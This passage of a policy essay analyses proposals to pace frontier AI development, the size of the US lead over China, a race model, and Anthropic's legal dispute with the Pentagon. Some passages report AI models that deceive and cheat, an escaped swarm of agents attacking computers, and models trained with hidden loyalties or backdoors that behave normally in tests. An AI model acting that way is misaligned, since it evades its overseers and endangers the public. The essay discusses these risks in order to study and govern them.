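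He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compares safety research on the models of that period to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. He believes even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

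He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, since some of this coordination raises legal problems.
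3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step has a limit, because if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Amodei wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He therefore accepts, at least for planning purposes, that China won't slow down, but argues that democracies can still slow down by less than their lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, quotes this limit at the start of her criticism of the proposal.

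Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to put this into practice. It would require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model, and to submit models to tests by the government or licensed outsiders. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. To limit the speed of self-improvement, the law would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days after training it, except for safety work.

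The last part of the law would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but does not say where the thresholds should be. Their level would determine how much the law slows developers down.

On its own, Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began a 14-day version of the waiting period. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so some delay probably happened. But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, and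 it went on releasing new products that autumn.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Amodei got more support from his main rivals than from the government. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among Amodei's supporters. Trump refused. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports him saying that America was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead.

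None of this answers the proposal very directly. Amodei also opposes a moratorium and wants America to stay ahead. To refute him, the government would have to show that America's lead is too short to give up any of it, or that a slowdown can't be kept within the limit.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a more personal objection from David Sacks, who said that Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he really believes frontier AI could end humanity. Amodei answers in Part 2 that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it. Whether that justifies building frontier models is debatable, but Sacks's objection doesn't show that American companies must go as fast as they can.

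Others suspected that the big companies wanted protection from competitors. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of complying with rules and can influence what the rules say. It adds that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that the model turned out to be harmless by today's standards. This is a fair reason to be wary of his predictions, though the July attack actually happened. His proposed law would cover only frontier companies, so it would spare smaller ones but still bind any newcomer that caught up.

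Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. He complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could block it. Amodei does want a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. That helps, but only if someone can make the officials follow it.

Chinese state media saw little difference between the two American camps. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the party newspaper Global Times, quotes several Chinese analysts who think both camps want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everybody else to slow down. He predicted that no American company would slow down. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said more generally that fear-mongering and confrontation would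 only hamper the global governance of AI.

Ma was at least partly wrong, since Anthropic postponed a training run and OpenAI paused some of its work and cancelled a release. But the suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation while American companies slow down. In Beijing, this looks like a plan to slow China down much more than America.

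### How long the lead is

Amodei's limit is useful only if somebody can measure the lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Part 2 says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Sacks puts the lead at 6 to 9 months. Britain's AI Security Institute puts it at 4 to 7 months, but for open models at hacking tasks.

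These estimates of the gap in time may be consistent with the small gap in scores in Stanford University's AI Index, which Qi cites as showing that the best American models perform only 2.7 percent better than the best Chinese ones. When the leading models already do well on a test, many months of progress may add only a few points.

A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from a model's public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. The author therefore adds a personal estimate of about two months to the American lead.

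China would be further behind if it had to do everything itself. ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind another. A company that trails by a few months can distil the leader's models, use methods the leader has shown to work and buy training data for much less than the leader paid. Sometimes a follower needs only to know that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

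To estimate how much this matters, ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress (IFP). The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which IFP thinks should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation halves that lead to about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch measured. The match gives the estimate some support, but less if the researchers had the observed gap in mind when they estimated the effect of distillation. IFP also had few experiments to draw on.

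### What slowing down would cost

ChinaTalk does not give the formula behind the 13 months. The simplest one that fits makes the lead grow with the logarithm of the compute advantage, R:

lead without copying = 3.25 × log₂ R months.

Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 divided by four is 3.25, so each time America halved its compute for building frontier models, its lead would shrink by 3.25 months. This formula is an inference from two numbers, and IFP may have used a different one.

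If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, as the formula implies, the frontier must advance as though compute grew about 13-fold a year. No country adds chips that fast, so the formula makes sense only if it also counts better methods. By the earlier estimate for chip controls, which counted only the growth of compute, losing all its rented and smuggled chips would set China back six to nine months. Under this formula, the same loss would set it back about two and a half months.

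The next table applies the formula to different cuts in American compute. It uses two assumptions about copying, because nobody knows whether China would still gain 6.5 months from it if the American lead were smaller.

| Compute given up | Advantage left | Lead without copying | Lead if copying still regains 6.5 months | Lead if copying regains half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
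| A quarter | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

On either assumption, America could halve the compute it uses for frontier development and stay ahead. The last column is probably closer to the truth, because a follower has less to copy when the leader has built less. But these cuts assume that America's total compute keeps growing. If America instead froze its compute while China's doubled every year, its lead would shrink by another 3.25 months each year until it was gone.

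Most safety rules would cost far less than this. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the American bills discussed in 2025. These required companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He guessed that the tests would cost about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the price of training a frontier model. People at AI companies told him that delay and added complexity would bring the total to about 1 percent of the training cost. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

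A 2 percent increase in costs would cut a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so each halving of it would set America back by 3.6 to 7.2 months, somewhat more than with IFP's numbers. Even then, the 2 percent increase would set America back by less than a week. By the IFP formula, selling China enough chips to cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold would set America back by more than seven months. Alexander finds it odd that some of the people who warn most loudly about safety rules also support those sales.

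He does accept that some regulation could hurt. A 2024 Colorado law requires hospitals, schools and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Such a law could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI, and he expects China to compete hardest on adoption. How much a rule hurts therefore depends a great deal on whom it covers.

Amodei's waiting periods go well beyond the rules whose cost Alexander estimated, because they take time as well as money. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of the waiting periods with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures below are medians, and the group stresses that they are very uncertain.

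| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

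The legal waiting period would therefore fit within a seven-month lead, with two to three and a half months to spare, but it might not fit within a four-month lead. These figures also don't account for China probably losing some progress if America slowed down, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

ChinaTalk applies this point mainly to a different policy, in which companies keep building models but wait longer to release them. If copying saves Chinese companies six months and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to learn from them. America's lead might stay the same or even grow. But the policy would not slow the growth of capabilities, and the July attack began in a test environment, so a later public release would not have prevented it. A longer delay would make America safer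 from a rival that copies its models and from criminals who want to use them, but it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most.

Slowing down might also save some time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A more careful company might have avoided these setbacks. But this can't be the main defence of a slowdown, because if caution always saved time, companies would have less need of a law to make them cautious.

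### When AI does the research

All this arithmetic assumes that a month of lead is worth about the same whenever a country uses it. That may stop being true if AI does more of the work of building AI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

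If the leading country's research doubles in speed, seven months of its work produces what used to take 14. Its lead then represents more progress, even if the gap in months stays the same. This could make it easier for the country to slow down without losing its lead.

Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its compute, about nine times China's, rather than its models' lead of a few months. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, if America used its entire lead to work on safety and then returned to full speed, its companies would gain 0.9 months on China every month and rebuild a seven-month lead in about eight months.

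China could avoid this by pooling its chips. If four equal Chinese companies combined theirs, they would have slightly more than the one American company in Parrack's comparison. American companies could pool their chips too, though they compete fiercely and the law may hinder them. Beijing has not gathered its chips into one project so far, but it might if it saw the Americans pause just before a breakthrough.

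Faster research also makes it more dangerous to slow down for too long. Suppose automated research is five times as fast as human research, and an American company could start it seven months before a Chinese one. If the American company waits six months, it still has one month alone, in which it makes five months' worth of progress at the human pace. If it waits ten months, the Chinese company has three months alone and makes 15 months' worth.

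A government that follows Amodei's limit should therefore slow down by clearly less than its best estimate of the lead, since current estimates range from four months to a year. It should also protect the lead from theft. Spies who steal a finished model can erase the whole lead in a day, and Parrack doubts that American companies are on course to keep out a determined state. Time spent on security may shorten the lead, but it makes what remains more dependable.

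But the argument about "falling behind" assumes that whoever develops powerful AI first will control it. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and armies. In the example above, the three months of automated research might give China a dominant position, but they might also give it a system that nobody there can control, which would be no better for America.

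### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this problem in a short mathematical paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The simplest version has two teams that know each other's abilities.

The leader has capability c₁, the follower has c₂, and the leader's advantage is Δ = c₁ − c₂. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if its rival does, where e is called enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

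Suppose the leader chooses safety s₁. The follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s₁ − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about s₁ − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s₁(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s₁(1 − e) ≥ s₁ − Δ, which simplifies to s₁ ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. Since s can't exceed 1, it chooses

s₁ = min(1, Δ/e).

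If the leader's advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Doubling the advantage to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5, and so does halving enmity to 0.4 while the advantage stays at 0.2. With both changes, the leader can be completely safe.

The formula gives some support both to people who want a bigger lead and to people who want better relations with China, but it also shows how pursuing one aim can undermine the other. If chip controls raise the advantage from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5. The reaction in the Global Times suggests this danger is real, although newspaper commentary is a poor measure of what Chinese leaders would risk to avoid losing.

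In the derivation, the leader has to cut corners because the follower is willing to take risks to stop it from winning. The final formula includes the follower's enmity but not the leader's, so Americans' own fear of a Chinese victory doesn't affect the result. An American government that wants room to be careful should therefore care how much China fears an American victory, and talk of "global dominance" probably makes that fear worse.

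The model can also describe competition within America. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Δ between them is tiny, they will neglect safety even if China is far behind. This is a good argument for a law that binds all of them. A 60-day wait would use up much of a company's lead over its American rivals if it waited alone, but would change the gaps between them little if they all had to wait.

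The real race differs from the model because it has more than two teams, companies can change their minds partway through, and some safety measures, such as protecting models from theft, may slow a company very little or even help the leader. The paper also finds that knowing more about each other's capabilities can make the teams less safe, because teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to take fewer precautions. Better measurements of the lead would help a government apply Amodei's limit, but if the lead turned out to be short, the government might give up on safety out of fear.

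### Whether any lead would feel long enough

Qian doubts that better numbers would settle the matter. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that America needed stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that it could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that for many people the right size for the lead is simply larger than it is now.

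She argues that people keep finding new reasons to think China is about to catch up, even though its models have consistently trailed. They point to its engineers, electricity and data, or to its success in selling AI and getting businesses to use it. She thinks most of this matters little to a slowdown of a few months. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power doesn't make up for a lack of chips. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese companies train their models largely on the same Western text as American companies.

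The rebuttal about electricity is convincing as long as China is short of chips. The one about data is weaker where the state owns the best data, as it does in facial recognition. But if China's strength is in getting factories and offices to use AI, building a new frontier model two months sooner would do little to match it.

American politicians often treat any loss of the lead as dangerous. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks both worried about China eroding the US lead. People who want something from Congress can also use this fear. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If Qian is right, opponents of regulation will still say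 "get ahead first" when the US leads by two years.

The best reply is that wanting a larger lead is ordinary caution, rather than the anxiety Qian describes, because nobody knows how large the present lead is. The tests might miss an important Chinese strength, a spy might steal a model, or automated research might make a small mistake much more harmful. On this view, a government that loses its lead may never regain it, whereas holding too much of it in reserve only means giving up some safety work.

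This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it treats the lost safety work as a small matter. If Amodei is right about the swarms, going too fast could also do irreversible damage. Caution about China then has to be weighed against caution about AI.

Caution about China also doesn't require an unlimited lead. A government that assumes a seven-month lead and keeps two months in reserve in case it is wrong can give up five, which would cover Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait. A more nervous government might keep four in reserve and choose a shorter wait. Anyone who thinks even this is too risky should be able to say how many months would be enough and what evidence would show that America had them. If they can't, Qian's diagnosis probably applies to them.

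### Slowing down together

Lifland's complaint is almost the opposite of Trump's. He thinks nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. No plausible American lead is that long. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an agreement. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

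Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An American law alone would not stop China from building it. This is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a 60-day wait, because a permanent ban would eventually erase any American lead.

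Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The question is fair, because fear of China is no reason to reject a pause that China has joined and others can verify. Amodei has other reasons, including the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, but he would need to defend those separately.

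A joint slowdown depends on the US and Chinese governments being able to check on each other. Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS warned that agreements on AI would need verification instead of trust. They expected the summit to disappoint the company leaders who had called for coordinated pacing. During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in Part 2. They had already held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and they planned more for November 2026.

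Embedded evaluators could become part of a verification system, since they would see how a company trains its models as well as what it releases. But according to thezvi, even the American companies that promised evaluators employee-like access have given them less, partly to protect trade secrets. A Chinese company would be at least as reluctant to admit inspectors who might report to Washington, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at OpenAI.

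The hotline is much easier because neither side has to reveal how it builds its models. If another swarm of agents escaped and attacked computers in both countries, a quick explanation could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack by the other. Neither government could use the hotline to check whether the other had slowed down.

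## Surveillance and control inside democracies

People in the pacing debate disagreed about how much of its lead America could give up for safety, but most of them assumed that the right country had the lead. The case for acceleration depends on the same assumption. If the US government used AI against its own citizens, beating China would protect Americans from the Chinese government but not from their own. This became a practical problem in 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, over what the military could do with Claude.

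### What each side demanded

Both sides accept the basic facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive hacking. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

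In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it work without the limits, which would mean treating Claude as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

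In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass surveillance on principle and thought the law was out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of these records, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. An agency that did this might not break any law, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would not prevent it.

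He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He thinks democracies may eventually need them, but that today's models are too unreliable. He offered to help the department improve their reliability.

### What the government did

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

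The government did not always act as if it believed this. On the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case against the company, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. Agencies also kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

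Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it and gave it no chance to respond first | The law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motives, and the department reasonably feared that Anthropic would restrict Claude |
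| Effect | Struck down one designation and the ban on unrelated business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department |

The courts also emphasised different technical facts. Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, found that Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model once it is on military systems. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals ruling, worried that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considers necessary. Both judges could be right, because Anthropic can't change the model the military already has but trains the next one. In her dissent, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply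 chain risk*, Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could let the government blacklist almost any contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

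The department has meanwhile replaced Claude for many of its uses. In September it was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael complained on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would go well beyond the two limits in the court record.

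### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government in the case, argues that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a technology creates a danger in war, even if it has no intention of sabotage. As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which an officer facing an incoming missile would not have time to do.

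The argument about accountability is strong. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company that refuses to help with mass surveillance could later refuse to help investigate its friends. Anthropic itself says operational decisions belong to the military.

But this doesn't justify what the government did. Lin noted that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Refusing a supplier's terms is a normal part of business, but Hegseth also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which would have punished Anthropic for its terms.

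It is also unclear which elected officials should set the limits on surveillance. A contract that allows all lawful uses leaves those limits to old laws and the executive's own reading of them. If voters should decide, Congress is the natural body to act for them, but it has not updated the law on buying personal records. Until it does, this kind of surveillance will in practice have either limits set by a company or very few limits.

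A company that refuses to provide mass surveillance can also help restrain the state, as reluctant police officers used to do. In this case the check was weak, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and so could not tell whether its limits were followed. The department also needed only about seven months to replace Claude on classified systems.

### The four tools Amodei fears

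A month before the deadline, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had explained at length why he wanted such limits. He is concerned with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He fears that someone could use it to seize power or keep it, with four tools in particular:

- Fully autonomous weapons, such as enormous swarms of armed drones
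- Surveillance that can read almost everybody's communications and pick out the disloyal
- Propaganda fitted to each person by an AI that has come to know them well
- Strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", which could outplan any human opponent

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party having these tools, but he also worries about democratic governments having them. Many of the safeguards that keep those governments from turning an army or an intelligence service on the public depend on such an operation needing a lot of people.

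He would completely ban democracies from using two of the tools at home, mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons and strategic advice under strict safeguards, because democracies may need them against autocracies that already have them. The dispute with the Pentagon therefore involved only one of his two absolute prohibitions.

The distinction between foreign and domestic use is hard to maintain. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, but a model that can search foreigners' messages can also search Americans' messages. Weapons designed to defend a border could also attack a crowd in the capital. Amodei's position therefore depends on someone being able to check whom the government uses these tools on.

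He also writes that AI companies are themselves a risk, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. They control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use the models, and have daily contact with many millions of people whom they could try to manipulate. He wants outsiders to watch the companies and their ties to government closely, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to do certain things, such as stockpile weapons. Such promises would be worth more if the embedded evaluators he later proposed could check them.

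### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could use advanced AI to take over even an established democracy. The most overt is to build AI loyal to a single leader, such as an automated army that obeys a president personally. A race with China would make this easier, because generals could say there was no time to test what the systems would refuse to do, and military secrecy would make it harder for Congress to find out.

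Competition could make this route harder. If an army bought its AI from several companies, a leader would need to win over all of them or replace much of the army's AI. But companies competing for the contract might drop safeguards that a rival had insisted on.

One remedy is to train military AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, but the appeals ruling could make companies nervous about doing so. If the law covers what a supplier builds into its model, whatever the reason, the Pentagon might try to blacklist a company whose model refuses orders the company considers illegal. A court might well reject the blacklisting, but the company would have to risk losing in court.

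The second route is a hidden loyalty. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve him when it mattered. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. In the memo, Michael similarly warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found nothing to support the charge against Anthropic in particular, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government should therefore worry about hidden loyalties in every supplier's models.

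If an AI project lets only a few people inspect its models, to keep out Chinese spies, it is also less likely to catch one of those few giving a model a hidden loyalty. Rival companies can help by testing each other's models, because several companies are unlikely to have hidden the same loyalty.

The third route is exclusive access to the best AI, which requires no tampering. A small group could use it to plan a coup, break into military networks or design weapons while everyone else had only older models. Fear of China strengthens the case for putting the best researchers and chips into one secret national project, whose leaders would have no domestic rival. If several companies are within a few months of each other, none keeps such an advantage for long, unless AI research becomes so fast that a few months are enough to seize power.

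Selective releases, like that of Mythos, and longer delays before release seem sensible for other reasons, but both would increase this risk by lengthening the time during which only a few people have the best AI. To reduce the risk, Forethought proposes giving access to several groups that can check on each other, which could include Congress and the courts as well as the executive. That would preserve much of the benefit of a slow release, though every additional user makes a leak more likely.

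Competition also pressures companies to neglect safety, but a law that applied to all of them could reduce this pressure without merging them into one project.

### Systems already in use

A government doesn't need AI this advanced to control people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems in different countries from the original idea to their present use, based on audits, procurement notices, government statements and investigative reports.

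| System | Place and purpose | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, reading number plates | Cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and informal sharing that lets federal agencies get around state laws |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain, finding suspects in the street | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | The software wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often |
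| Lavender | Israel, recommending targets in Gaza | A 10 percent error rate, and analysts who spent about 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, flagging people to the police | Advanced surveillance combined with simple rules led to mass detention |
| Sfera | Moscow, paying for the metro by face | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

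The researchers found that many of the same features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. These features include gaps in the law, users who ignored the rules, and data that officials collected for one purpose and used for another. The researchers also found that a system can be dangerous without being under central control. Flock's cameras belong to many customers, including businesses and residents' associations, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for abuses or to shut the network down.

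These findings leave open whether democracies are safer than autocracies. The study looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later research, so it was unlikely to find that democracies have better protection. It also did not compare how much harm the systems do. A welfare check that wrongly flags an immigrant is unfair, but it does less harm than a detention camp.

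The researchers' evidence also suggests that the political system affects what happens after a problem comes to light. Outside evaluators worked with local officials to test both the Amsterdam software and the British vans. Amsterdam was the only one of the six governments to formally scrap its system, which it did after audits found bias. Lavender may also be out of use, partly because of international pressure. But the American and British systems are still expanding despite democratic oversight.

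### Whether the market has spread power

Flock shows one way a market can add to the state's power. Its customers mostly wanted to protect their own streets or shops, but together they paid for a surveillance network that police across the country can search. The data brokers that worry Amodei have a similar effect, because a government can buy data from them that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

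Andreessen's claim that markets put AI in everybody's hands is true of chatbots but much less true of the best models. Training one costs about $25 billion, going by Scott Alexander's figures, and few companies can afford that. The top American companies, most of them run by Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, also have far more compute than their Chinese rivals. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker.

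But these companies are only months ahead of the open-weight models that others publish. The market has therefore concentrated control of the newest models in a few companies while spreading slightly older ones widely. This is reassuring if power depends on having AI at all, but not if it depends on having the best AI during a few critical months, as in Forethought's third route.

Rapid development probably makes the concentration worse, because each generation of models costs more and the companies that sell the most can best afford the next one. But it has not yet produced a monopoly. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had models good enough for the work. Competition kept Anthropic from dictating to the government, but it also helped the government get around Anthropic's refusal.

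### Courts, elections and rival firms

People who want democracies to lead can accept much of this and still point to how the dispute went. Anthropic publicly defied the president, sued his government and won one of its cases. Lin called the measures against it "illegal and baseless". The company then went public at an enormous valuation. A Chinese company that defied the security services could not expect a similar outcome.

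In a democracy, other people can also openly take a company's side against the government in court, even if they work for its rivals. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former military leaders, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google.

Rival firms have a more mixed record. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised his concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In July, however, OpenAI said its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits look much like Anthropic's. They may be weaker in practice, since Amodei called the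 safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Or the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin found. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to know how much the limits differ.

Courts are slow and tend to defer to the government in wartime. Lin's ruling came six months after Trump's order. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". A race with China might not end the way wars usually do, and if judges came to treat it as a permanent emergency, they might defer to the government for decades.

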